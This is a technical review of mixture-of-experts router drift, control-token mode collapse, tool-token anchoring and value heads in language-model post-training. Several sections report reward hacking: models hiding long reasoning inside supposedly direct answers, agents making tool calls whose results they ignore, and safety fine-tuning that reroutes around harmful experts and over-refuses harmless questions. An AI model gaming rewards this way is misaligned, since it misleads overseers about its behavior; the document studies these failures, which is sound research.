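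The swap is strong evidence that changes in the router's weights caused the imbalance. It also suggests that those changes did not measurably help the model's performance, since undoing them did not hurt it. This fits the strict sense of drift as movement that the training goal did not require. If a router pretrained on trillions of tokens can become unbalanced in 20 steps, a new one may be at greater risk under similar training.

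The unbalanced model scored as well as the repaired one, so the cold experts had not yet reduced its measured abilities. The more immediate problem is that developers spread the experts across many processors, and the processors with busy experts become overloaded. Freezing the router doesn't entirely solve this. The developers also report crashes when a group of processors received over 30 times the average load within a small part of a batch, although the full batch was fairly balanced.

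The developers measured the effect on load at one of the model's 70 layers, so the experiment also doesn't show that the router's weights moved further than the experts' weights. The optimizer may also have contributed. In the previous training stage, the router used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, while the large weight matrices used a different method. If the same split applied during reinforcement learning, as seems likely, the router's updates may have been sizeable even where its gradient carried little useful signal.

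### A frozen router that did not prevent collapse

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Most reinforcement learning systems generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both hold the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and so make different rounding errors. These errors change the token probabilities slightly in an ordinary network, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can decide which expert processes a token when two are almost tied for the last place in $S$.

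In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the routers' selections differed between the inference and training engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the selections differ, the training engine computes gradients for experts that did not help generate the token.

The paper's remedy is Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. The inference engine records which experts it selected, and the training engine uses the same ones. The weights $g_i$ still come from the current scores, so the router keeps learning. The table compares R3 with three alternatives on math problems, using the base Qwen3 model. Truncated importance sampling reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at 2, and doesn't change the routing. The objective again has no KL term to a reference, and training uses no balancing loss.

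| Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7 | step 105 |
| GRPO, router frozen | 62.5 | about step 120 |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 69.2 | none by step 180 |
| GRPO with R3 | 70.7 | none by step 180 |

Freezing the router delayed the collapse by about 15 steps and hardly changed the best score. The paper concludes that the collapse involves degradation across the model's parameters, not a malfunction of the router alone.

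This is compatible with the MiMo result, because the two models failed in different ways. The MiMo run lost its load balance but kept its benchmark scores, whereas the Qwen3 run lost its scores. Freezing a router's weights directly prevents only the loss of load balance. A frozen router still receives hidden states that change as the layers below it train, and rounding errors still resolve near-ties differently in the two engines. So the routes still vary, and the mismatch that R3 removes was still present in the frozen Qwen3 run.

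The MiMo developers, by contrast, already used R3 in their reinforcement learning to deal with the mismatch between engines, so freezing only had to solve the drift in the router's weights. There is little reason to think they could have relied on freezing alone.

The table also allows a narrower reading than "the model as a whole", which is that the difference between the engines causes the collapse. R3 and truncated importance sampling both correct for that difference, and both kept the model stable with a trainable router, although importance sampling does not change the routing. It is likely that mismatched gradients damage many parts of the model and that the router amplifies the mismatch. Importance sampling was less reliable than R3, however. On a fine-tuned version of the same model, it only delayed the collapse from step 60 to step 105, while R3 again prevented it.

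Much of this danger should disappear in DPO. Its responses come from a fixed dataset, and the training engine can compute both the policy's and the reference's probabilities, so DPO doesn't need an inference engine. The drift in the MiMo router is more relevant to DPO, since it requires only that a gradient reaches the router and nothing anchors it. But the MiMo run also generated its own training data, and a fixed dataset might produce slower drift or none.

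### What freezing costs

Freezing a router can keep it stable only if its existing choices suit the new objective, an assumption Zhang and colleagues question. They tested freezing on a model with 385 million parameters, trained on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The model has eight experts per layer, one of which processes each token. They also tried copying the router scores from the previous policy and, separately, reusing its choice of experts. None of the three methods made training satisfactorily stable. This evidence is weaker than the MiMo comparison because it consists of training curves from a very small model, but it suggests that freezing doesn't always help.

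Their own method, Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO), lets the router move but gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed a lot. For each token, it compares the router's current probabilities $r$ with the probabilities $r_{\mathrm{old}}$ under the policy that generated the data, for the experts that the older policy chose:

$$\gamma=\exp\big(-\,\text{average of }|\log r-\log r_{\mathrm{old}}|\big)$$

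The average is over layers and chosen experts. If a typical probability has halved or doubled, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the token's importance ratio, which scales its update, is halved. A floor keeps $\gamma$ from becoming too small. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, while a floor of 0.2 suppressed so many tokens that the model learned less.

Unlike a reference policy, RSPO directly uses the router's choices. The older policy is a recent version of the model and moves along with it, so RSPO slows the router's drift without tying the router to its starting point. Its stated objective, like those of the other methods in the comparison, has no KL term to a frozen reference.

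On five math benchmarks, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 74.2 before training, 71.5 after GRPO and 77.1 after RSPO. Two methods that take the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, without using information from the router, both reached 76.4. RSPO also uses this averaging and scored only 0.7 points higher, so most of its gain over GRPO probably comes from the averaging.

The design resembles FusionRoute in one detail. Zhang and colleagues pass no gradient through $\gamma$. When they let the gradient through on the small model, training collapsed after about 40 steps. A term that measures routing can thus destabilize training if the model can lower its loss by changing that term.

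In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) compares a frozen router with one that receives random noise during training. Both runs used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and neither collapsed, but at the same training step validation accuracy was 0.555 with the frozen router and 0.650 with the noisy one. Verma doesn't say in describing the comparison whether the runs used a KL penalty.

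Verma links the difference to the hidden states, which moved back towards the base model under the frozen router and away from it under the noisy one. The book describes this evidence as correlational, and two runs could hardly establish more than that. Even so, the accuracy gap runs against the MiMo finding that the router did not need to move. The noise may have helped by keeping more experts in use, in which case the router's freedom to learn was not the main advantage.

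### Different routes to the same text

Jin and colleagues show that two routes through a model can produce identical token probabilities and still train different experts, which is the point that matters most for a reference policy.

Suppose a layer uses $K$ experts, and two routes differ only in the last one, which is expert A on the first route and expert B on the second. A and B have equal weight and happen to give the same output on the current input. The layer's output is then the same on both routes, as is everything computed from it, including the probability of the next token. But by the gradient rule above, the token updates A and not B on the first route, and B and not A on the second, so the two routes lead to different models after the update.

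This is a proof by construction. Jin and colleagues don't measure how often such a case occurs, and two experts will rarely agree exactly. But the R3 measurements suggest that routes often differ while the probabilities hardly change. Although 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer, the KL divergence between the two engines was only about 0.0015 nats per token, and the probability changed by more than a factor of two for about one token in 4,000.

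A DPO reference cannot detect such a change in routing, because the margin depends only on the probabilities of the two responses. A KL penalty on the text cannot detect it either.

A defender of the first view can reply that what matters is the model's behavior, which is the same here. That is a reasonable answer for a finished model, at least on the inputs that developers have tested. It is weaker during training because equal outputs don't guarantee equal updates, as with the rescaled LoRA adapter. Experts A and B may also produce different outputs on other inputs, even if they agree on this one.

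Jin and colleagues use routing as an extra signal for filtering responses. For each response, they compare how often each expert was active during generation and during training, average the difference over the layers, and drop the 8% of responses with the largest average. They combine this filter with truncated importance sampling. Their objective has no stated KL term to a reference model.

The test of the filter used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with generation and training running independently, so many responses came from outdated versions of the policy. Averaged over two years of AIME, a math competition, the best accuracy with the filter was 65.4%, compared with 59.9% for importance sampling alone and 60.9% for R3. The filter made no real difference on a set of logic puzzles, and its advantage on AIME mostly vanished with fresh responses. The comparison also lacks a version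 that drops 8% of responses at random. The results offer some support for the idea that routing contains useful information that token probabilities miss, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setting.

### Safety training that changes the route and not the expert

In the MiMo experiment, the router's movement was useless but did no measured harm to the model's answers. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the router's movement produced much of the change that developers wanted to come from the experts.

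Researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which ordinarily involves no reference policy, to train OLMoE to refuse harmful requests. OLMoE is a small mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts per layer, and they updated all its parameters. On three sets of difficult test prompts, the share of harmless answers rose from 10–47% to at least 99%. A developer who looked only at these answers would have concluded that the training had worked.

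Liang and colleagues then forced the fine-tuned model to process each prompt through the experts that the original model would have used, but let it write its answer normally. The share of harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%. Between a quarter and a half of the improvement survived, so some experts had become safer. The rest of the improvement depended on the new routes. The experts most closely linked to harmful answers were active 15% to 18% less often after training, partly because the model had learned to avoid them instead of correcting them.

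Their alternative trains those experts with the router frozen, then separately trains the router to route difficult versions of a harmful request like the plain versions the model already refuses. With the original routes restored, this model still gave harmless answers at least 94% of the time.

The comparison is a little less conclusive than it looks, because the alternative method barely changes the routing, so restoring the old routes disturbs that model much less than the fully fine-tuned one. Experts that have adapted to new routes might also perform worse on the old ones for reasons unrelated to safety. A further test by Liang and colleagues partly answers this concern. When they restored the original parameters of only the experts their method had repaired, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to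 92%.

Changed routing isn't necessarily a flaw. MidPO adds a router so that unsafe questions draw more on the safety adapter. Changed routing is a problem in OLMoE because the faulty experts remain in the model, and an unfamiliar prompt may still reach them. Repairing an expert and avoiding it both produce the desired refusal, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. A DPO loss on safety pairs would have the same ambiguity, with or without a reference, since both raise the probability of the preferred response.

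Full fine-tuning also made the model refuse at least half of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Unlike some of the other side effects, this one would have shown up in an ordinary test of the model's text, though the test would not have traced it to the router.

### New routers over LoRA modules

The closest case to a newly added router is in *ReMix* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studied models where each layer has several LoRA modules and a new router that weights them. The models were trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and no reference model, so the results concern the effects of the router being new, not how it responds to preference pairs.

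Qiu and colleagues measure concentration with the effective support size, which estimates how many modules really contribute to a layer's output. For weights $\pi_i$ that sum to 1, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\pi_i^2}$$

Eight equal weights give an effective number of 8, a single weight of 1 gives 1, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. When MixLoRA, an existing method, was trained on grade-school math problems with eight modules, the effective number for the most concentrated input in the last layer fell from around 4 at the start to 1 by step 1,000, and it never recovered. *Mixture of LoRA Experts* found the same tendency in gates over frozen adapters, so the concentration doesn't depend on the modules learning at the same time.

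Recovery is hard because the softmax gradient shrinks as the weights become unequal. With two modules, the gradient on each score is proportional to $\pi_1\pi_2$, which is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.0099 when one weight is 0.99. The router then gets about a 25th of the earlier signal. The module with the small weight also learns very slowly, because its gradient is multiplied by that weight.

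Qiu and colleagues trace the imbalance to random initialization. They prove that under certain conditions a new router probably starts with at most two modules that matter. Their example has eight modules and 1,024 inputs of size 1, with router weights drawn at a standard deviation of 1. The router's scores then have a standard deviation of 32, so one module will almost certainly get nearly all the weight. Kaiming initialization, a standard scheme they mention, would use much smaller weights and give the scores a standard deviation of only about 1.4. At that scale, their theorem no longer limits how many modules can matter at the start for such inputs. The measured starting value of 4 also suggests that training caused most of the imbalance in MixLoRA.

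Concentration on one module is not always a failure. Qiu and colleagues point out that different inputs can have different dominant modules. A router that sends every algebra question to one module and every geometry question to another would have an effective number of 1 on each input, and might still be working perfectly. The effective number can't detect routing collapse in the stricter sense, which means picking the same few modules whatever the input. The experiment does show that the other active modules use computation and contribute almost nothing.

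ReMix replaces the learned weights with a constant. The router selects a fixed number of modules, and each selected module gets the same weight. Because a constant has no gradient, the router is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative supervised loss as its reward. Qiu and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods with the same parameter budget. The constant weights guarantee that several modules contribute to every input, but the router could still choose the same modules every time.

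## Does mode collapse begin in control tokens and tool calls?

Two groups have reported that a control token collapsed early in training. A control token makes a choice much as a router does, but a reference model can score that choice if the token is in its vocabulary. These reports therefore suggest that failures also occur in parts that the reference model covers. Both groups used reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to DPO.

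### How one token sets the length of an answer

*Thinkless* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason at length on hard mathematics questions and answer easy ones briefly. A supervised warm-up first teaches it both styles. Each training question comes with a long answer from a reasoning model and a brief one from an ordinary model, and each answer opens with the control token for its style. Write $c$ for the control token and $a$ for the rest of the response. The probability of the whole response is then

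$$\pi(c,a\mid x)=\pi(c\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,c)$$

After the warm-up, the second factor can produce either style, so the first factor alone determines which one the user gets. With one version of the warm-up data, inserting the long-reasoning token by hand produced answers averaging 6,209 tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 84% were correct. Inserting the other token produced answers averaging 989 tokens, and 73% were correct.

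Reinforcement learning then has to teach the model when to use each token. *Thinkless* gives a correct short answer a reward of 1, a correct long answer $1-\gamma$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer $-1$. GRPO samples $G$ responses to the same question and gives each an advantage $A_i$, its reward minus the group's average. With $\gamma=0.5$, a group of one correct short answer, two correct long ones and one wrong answer averages 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and $-1.25$. (Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation.) The policy maximizes the average over questions of

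$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1. The control token is at position 0, and $T_i$ tokens follow it. The last term in the *Thinkless* objective penalizes divergence from a reference policy, presumably the model after the warm-up, which has already been trained on both tokens.

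### Unequal weights on the same choice

Under this objective, the number of long responses fell below 10 of the 1,024 sampled at each step within 120 steps. The model also gave short answers to hard questions.

*Thinkless* traces mode collapse to the factor $1/(T_i+1)$, which averages over the tokens of a response. A control token followed by 100 tokens carries 1/101 of the response's weight, and one followed by 1,000 carries 1/1001. The control token that selects the mode therefore gets little weight compared with the text, and the token for long reasoning gets less than the token for a short answer.

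A short calculation suggests that the inequality matters more than the low weight. Let $p$ be the probability of a long response to some question, and let $D$ be the average reward of long responses minus that of short ones. If all responses in a mode have the same length, with weights $a_L$ and $a_S$ on their control tokens, then for a large group and without clipping or the KL term, GRPO moves the log-odds of a long response in proportion to

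$$p(1-p)\,D\,\big[(1-p)\,a_L+p\,a_S\big]$$

The sign depends only on $D$, so on any single question the averaging changes how fast the choice moves but not its direction. The bias arises because the averaging gives some questions more weight than others. Suppose an easy question takes 100 tokens in short mode and 1,000 in long mode, and a hard one takes 1,000 and 10,000. At $p=0.5$ the bracket is 0.0055 for the easy question and 0.00055 for the hard one. If both modes always solve the easy question, then with $\gamma=0.5$, $D$ is $-0.5$. If long reasoning solves the hard one 60% of the time and short answers 20%, $D$ is $+0.5$. For a model that cannot yet tell the two questions apart, these effects should cancel, but GRPO gives the easy question ten times the weight and so pushes the model towards short answers.

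Recovery is also slow because, when $p$ is close to 0, the factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny and the bracket is close to $a_L$, the smaller of the two weights. With $p=0.01$, only 8% of groups of eight contain a long response, and the other groups provide no comparison between the modes.

The remedy in *Thinkless*, called Decoupled GRPO, gives the control token a fixed weight $\alpha$ and averages over the remaining tokens separately:

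$$\alpha\,\mathcal J_{i,0}+\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal J_{i,t}$$

where $\mathcal J_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token. The KL penalty stays as it was. With $\alpha=1/1000$, the control token before a 100-token answer has about a tenth of its former weight, while the one before a 10,000-token answer has ten times as much. The remedy therefore can't have worked by giving mode selection more weight across the board, because for short answers it did the opposite.

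A larger $\alpha$ isn't necessarily better. At 0.5, the model learned to choose between short and long responses much faster, but *Thinkless* warns that it then tends to assign questions to long reasoning before its short answers have had time to improve. At 1/1000, the share of long responses rose at first because they were more accurate, then fell as the short ones caught up in accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, trained model | Tokens, original | Tokens, trained | Long answers, trained |
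|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

The trained model reasons at length more often on the harder sets, so its choices reflect difficulty. For comparison, randomly sending MATH-500 questions to a reasoning model or an ordinary one gave 76% accuracy with 48% long answers. The savings on MATH-500 still lowered accuracy by four points.

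### An entropy reward on a single token

*AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images of documents. Some questions only require reading a label, while others require reasoning over a chart. After supervised training on answers with and without reasoning for every question, the models were trained with GRPO and soon answered everything without reasoning. The paper also attributes the collapse to the higher reward per token that short responses receive.

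They don't specify whether that first run had a KL term. Their final method builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL term and weights every token in a batch equally. Equal weighting removes the dependence on a response's own length, but Wang and colleagues consider it insufficient because it still treats the control token like any other. They therefore replace the control token's advantage with a separate reward:

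$$E=w\,\big[(1-s)\,H+s\,(1-H)\big]+p_{\mathrm{long}}+p_{\mathrm{short}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the choice in bits, which is 1 when the two modes are equally likely, 0.47 when they are split 90 to 10, and 0 when the model always picks the same one. The schedule $s$ rises during training. With the paper's preferred settings, it starts at 0.02, reaches 0.5 after 40% of the steps and ends near 1, so the reward favors an uncertain choice early in training and a confident one later. The last two terms discourage the model from opening with any token other than the two mode tokens.

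The weight $w$ is based on the relative accuracy of the two modes, reasoning and answering directly, among 16 sampled answers. It favors reasoning when both modes do badly and usually favors a direct answer when both do about equally well. But if 15 of the 16 samples reason and both modes are highly accurate, it favors reasoning, the model's existing tendency, because a single correct direct answer is weak evidence.

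The table shows what happened with different schedules for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward for the control token | ChartQA accuracy | Answers with reasoning | OCR-Reasoning accuracy | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 9% | 21.6% | 10% |
| High entropy throughout | 88.1% | 76% | 23.7% | 48% |
| Low entropy throughout | 87.8% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
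| High entropy, then low | 89.1% | 24% | 26.5% | 62% |

Rewarding low entropy from the start brought the collapse back. It barely showed on ChartQA, the easier benchmark, so a developer who tested only on ChartQA would have missed it. Despite the paired training data, the model started out reasoning in only about a tenth of its answers. Low entropy doesn't favor either mode in itself, but the model was already closer to never reasoning than to always reasoning.

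The entropy term may affect only the size of each training step, not which mode the step favors. $H$ is the same for every sampled answer to a question, so if training treats $E$ as an ordinary advantage, $H$ has no effect on average on which mode gains. Only $w$ can then favor one mode over the other. Early in training, the steps are largest where the model has no clear preference between modes, and later they are largest where it already strongly prefers one. On this reading, the accuracy comparison determines which mode gains, and the schedule keeps the model from settling on one by chance too early. Either way, the method kept both modes in use without a reference policy.

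### Reasoning inside the "non-thinking" answer

A healthy-looking split between the two modes can also be misleading. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that signal a direct answer by closing their reasoning section immediately. The marker that closes the section is already in these models' vocabulary, so it isn't an added component.

Their starting reward gives 2 points for a correct direct answer, 1 for a correct reasoned answer, 0 for a wrong reasoned answer, and −1 for a wrong direct answer. An answer counts as direct or reasoned based only on where the marker appears, so a model can close the reasoning section at once, reason at length in the answer, and still get 2 points if it is correct. In an earlier model trained with such a reward, Gan and colleagues found that "non-thinking" answers to AIME questions averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with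 11,976 for openly reasoned ones.

Their remedy limits the length of direct answers to each question. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after an open reasoning section, since these should be about as long as a genuine direct answer. If no sampled answer contains open reasoning, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A supposedly direct answer that exceeds the limit scores $-2$, even if it is correct.

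To see how often reasoning leaked into direct answers, they counted answers with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively":

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the length limit | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| With the length limit | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

The word count is a crude measure, but the response lengths are consistent with it. With the limit, direct answers averaged 837 tokens across five benchmarks. The model's overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while its average response length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893.

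Neither run's stated loss has a KL term, so the reward made the difference. A long supervised warm-up also seems to help. The *Thinkless* model, warmed up on about 2 million examples, leaked even less, with direct answers of about 400 tokens. But Gan and colleagues also found that it answered directly at most 5% of the time on these harder benchmarks, so there were few answers in which it could leak.

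### Tool tokens and the rows that hold them

A tool token is also a choice within the text. *ToolkenGPT* adds one row to the model's output layer for each tool. If $W$ contains the rows for ordinary tokens, $U$ the new rows and $h$ the final hidden state, the next token follows the distribution

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big([W;\,U]\,h\big)$$

When the model generates a tool token, the system pauses generation and shows the model a few example calls to that tool. The model fills in the arguments, the tool runs, and its result is inserted into the text. The training sentences have the tool token in place of the result, such as a token for squaring a number where "256" would appear. Training updates only $U$, which has about 20,000 numbers for four arithmetic tools and hidden states with 5,120 entries.

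An older reference has only the rows in $W$, so the usual KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is infinite, but the divergence in the opposite direction is finite. If the tools take a total probability $q$ at some position, every ordinary token's old probability is multiplied by $1-q$, and the divergence is $-\log(1-q)$, or 0.36 nats for $q=0.3$. However, a penalty on this divergence would be lowest if the model never called a tool.

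Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, anchor the rows directly. Their method, TokenLearning, builds a prior vector for each tool from the words in its name, starts the tool's row there, and adds a penalty on the distance from it:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{next\ token}}+\lambda\,\|U-U_0\|^2$$

where $U_0$ contains the prior vectors. Starting a row at the vector for "add" is not a neutral setting. If the model would have written "add" with probability 0.2, the word and the tool now get 0.167 each. But it makes the first calls likely in roughly the right places.

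Training uses an ordinary supervised loss, with no losing responses and no reference policy. The table gives accuracy at different penalty strengths. GSM8K-XL has 568 grade-school problems with large numbers, and the one-step part of FuncQA has 68 questions that require tools such as powers and roots.

| $\lambda$ | GSM8K-XL, Llama 2 13B | GSM8K-XL, Llama 2 70B | FuncQA, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
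| 0.000001 | 22.5% | 49.8% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 23.2% | 49.3% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 28.7% | 54.0% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 28.5% | 54.2% | 58% |
| 0.02 | 28.0% | 53.5% | 55% |

On GSM8K-XL, the 13B model solves about 35 more problems with a moderate penalty ($\lambda=0.001$) than with the weakest one. On FuncQA, the strongest penalty yields about seven fewer correct answers than the best one. The difference is small, but it fits the expected pattern, in which a strong penalty keeps the new row from moving far enough during training. On a third task, planning household actions, the 13B model's success rate hardly changes with $\lambda$.

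The ablation has no run without the penalty. *ToolkenGPT* is the nearest substitute, and its rows scored 21.7% and 47.9% on GSM8K-XL in the same experiments, close to the results with the weakest penalty. Rows that started from the tools' names solved only one more problem than rows that started from unrelated words on the 13B model, and nine more on the 70B, so for these tools the pull during training probably mattered more than the starting point. The ablation is the best evidence here that an anchor on a new token's own parameters can help, though it measures accuracy and doesn't show that any row would have collapsed without the anchor.

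### Tool calls that don't help

Most current agents call tools by writing a structured request in ordinary text, so no new token is involved, but they fail in similar ways. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes *tool-call hacking* in agents that research a question by searching several sources. The usual reward combines a score for well-formed calls with a score for the final answer, and an agent can earn both without its reasoning depending on anything the tools return.

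Ma and colleagues retrained an agent, DeepResearcher, after adding a knowledge graph to its web search and web browser. Web search then made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and the browser, which reads the pages that search finds, made up only 3.2%. In another test, they replaced everything a tool returned with the single word "content", and the agent often continued as though it had found the information it needed.

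The training method makes the agent state after each tool call whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it used. One reward checks that the citations exist and match the verdict. Another measures how much the probability of "helpful" falls when the cited passages are replaced with unrelated text. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6, and if it doesn't change, the reward is zero. A third reward is initially based on whether the cited evidence supports the answer and gradually shifts to whether the answer is correct.

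The resulting agent spread its calls more evenly. A judge model accepted 67.2% of its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered accuracy on a biomedical test from 38.9% to 31.8% for the original DeepResearcher but only from 45.6% to 43.9% for the new agent.

The new agent also had a supervised start on examples from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. An ablation comes closer to doing so. When the reward for evidence that supports the answer was removed, training became unstable and often collapsed late on. Ma and colleagues train with GRPO and mention no KL term. A heavy preference for one tool isn't always a fault, since web search may be the most useful of the three. The test with the meaningless results is stronger evidence that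 something had gone wrong.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) study tool calls that the model doesn't need. They sorted grade-school math questions by whether each model could solve them at least half the time without tools. Six commercial models made 0.53 calls per question on those they could solve and 0.58 on the rest, so they called tools almost as often when they didn't need them. On the solvable questions, access to tools lowered average accuracy from 93.2% to 86.4%. Part of that drop may come from the sorting, which selects questions where the model happened to do well without tools, but this can't explain drops as large as a small Llama model's fall from 89% to 39%.

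Zeng and colleagues link tool overuse to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Tool calls rose by as much as 65% during such training. Also rewarding efficiency cut calls by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, without loss of accuracy. Training with either reward probably involved no reference model, because it used DAPO.

Their DPO experiment is a rare source of evidence from preference pairs. They sampled 1,024 answers to each training question to estimate what the model could do, then preferred correct answers with few tool calls over answers with too many. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut tool use by 82.8% and improved accuracy by 3%. Standard DPO uses a reference model, which here would be one that overuses tools, so a stronger pull towards it would have preserved the overuse.

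### Reward, share of gradient or missing reference

None of these studies compares the same run with and without a reference, but the KL penalty is simple enough here to work out what it could have done. For a response that opens with a control token, it splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(c,a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c,a)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\big]+\sum_c\pi(c)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid c)\big]$$

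If the reference picks each mode half the time, the first term for a policy that always answers briefly is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for this complete collapse is 0.07, where rewards run from $-1$ to 1. If the reference reasons in only 10% of its answers, like the model of Wang and colleagues before reinforcement learning, the penalty for abandoning reasoning is 0.01. The penalty for losing a mode is therefore very small, even though the reference fully covers the control token.

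Hidden reasoning would incur a larger KL penalty. In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, it rose from 3.9% of direct answers to 94.2%, which requires the policy to move at least 2.8 nats on those answers from where it stood at step 100. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty would be at least 0.28, compared with a gain of 1 point for each correct answer. A KL penalty might therefore have slowed the hack, but the lower bound is too loose to tell whether it would have prevented it.

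The control token's share of the gradient explains the collapse in *Thinkless* better than a missing reference term does, since the reference term was present both before and after the fix. Gradient share can't explain the hidden reasoning or the unused search results, where the model did what the reward encouraged. Those failures also occurred without any new token. A better reward reduced them, although Ma and colleagues also changed the initial supervised training.

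DPO instead gives a control token the same weight as any other token, however long the response is, because its loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. If one response in a pair opens with the long-reasoning token and the other with the short one, raising the preferred token's probability from 50% to 99% widens the log-probability gap between them by 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, this adds only 0.46 to the margin. In the FusionRoute example, a shift of 0.2 nats on each of 300 tokens added 6 to the margin. Changing a control token is therefore a less effective way to lower the DPO loss than making small changes across many tokens, contrary to the prediction from the argument about uncovered parts.

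The control token could still collapse as a side effect. If annotators prefer the short answer in 80% of such pairs, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ converges to a log-probability gap between the short and long answers that is 13.9 nats wider than the reference model's. If the control token accounts for a third of that increase, a model that started with an even split would reason at length on only 1% of questions, even though annotators preferred the long answer on 20%. The model would have to learn which questions those are from the pairs, because the reference doesn't contain that information.

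## What goes wrong with value heads, and what holds them

Any anchor for a value head has to be something other than the reference policy, such as the head's training target, its starting weights or a second loss on the layers beneath it. The reference policy can score a control token that is in its vocabulary, but it can't score a value head's output, because that output is a number and language models assign probabilities only to tokens.

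Developers use value heads either as reward heads, which score a finished response, or as critics, which predict partway through a response how much reward it will receive once finished. Most of the evidence on both comes from reinforcement learning or from training separate reward models, and only a few studies train a value head alongside a DPO loss.

### What a pairwise loss leaves open

A linear head computes $V=v^\top h+b$ from the hidden state $h$. If it learns from preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, one step of gradient descent moves its parameters in proportion to

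$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v}=\sigma\big(V_l-V_w\big)\,(h_w-h_l),\qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b}=0$$

where the subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing responses. The bias $b$ cancels, so it keeps its starting value however long training lasts. Any other constant that the two responses to a prompt share cancels in the same way. The scale is also open when the labels are unanimous, because doubling $v$ lowers the loss on every pair that the head already ranks correctly.

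This ambiguity does no harm when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, since the same constant is added to all their values, but it matters when someone compares values across prompts or compares a value with an actual reward. Training the head by regression to predict the reward itself removes the ambiguity, because every input then has a target. Most critics learn by regression, so their problems tend to come at the start of training, before the regression has taken effect.

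Plain DPO gives a value head no gradient, but it can still make the head's predictions wrong. If the head shares its layers with the policy, a shift $\delta$ in the hidden states changes every value by $v^\top\delta$. *ECHO* found in experiments that preference training can produce a large shift of this kind, common to nearly all responses. Such a shift would change the responses' absolute values while preserving their ranking within each prompt.

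### How a random head distorts the layers beneath it

A new head normally starts with random weights on top of pretrained layers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that training both together from that start can damage the layers. They study a two-layer linear model $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, in which $B$ produces the features and $v$ is the head. With training inputs in the rows of $X$ and targets $Y$, the gradient of the squared error is

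$$\nabla_B\mathcal L=2\,v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

Training never changes the features along a direction $u$ that no training input contains, because $Xu=0$. It does change the features along directions in the data, fitting them to a head that is still wrong. The final head fits the changed features but no longer fits the unchanged ones.

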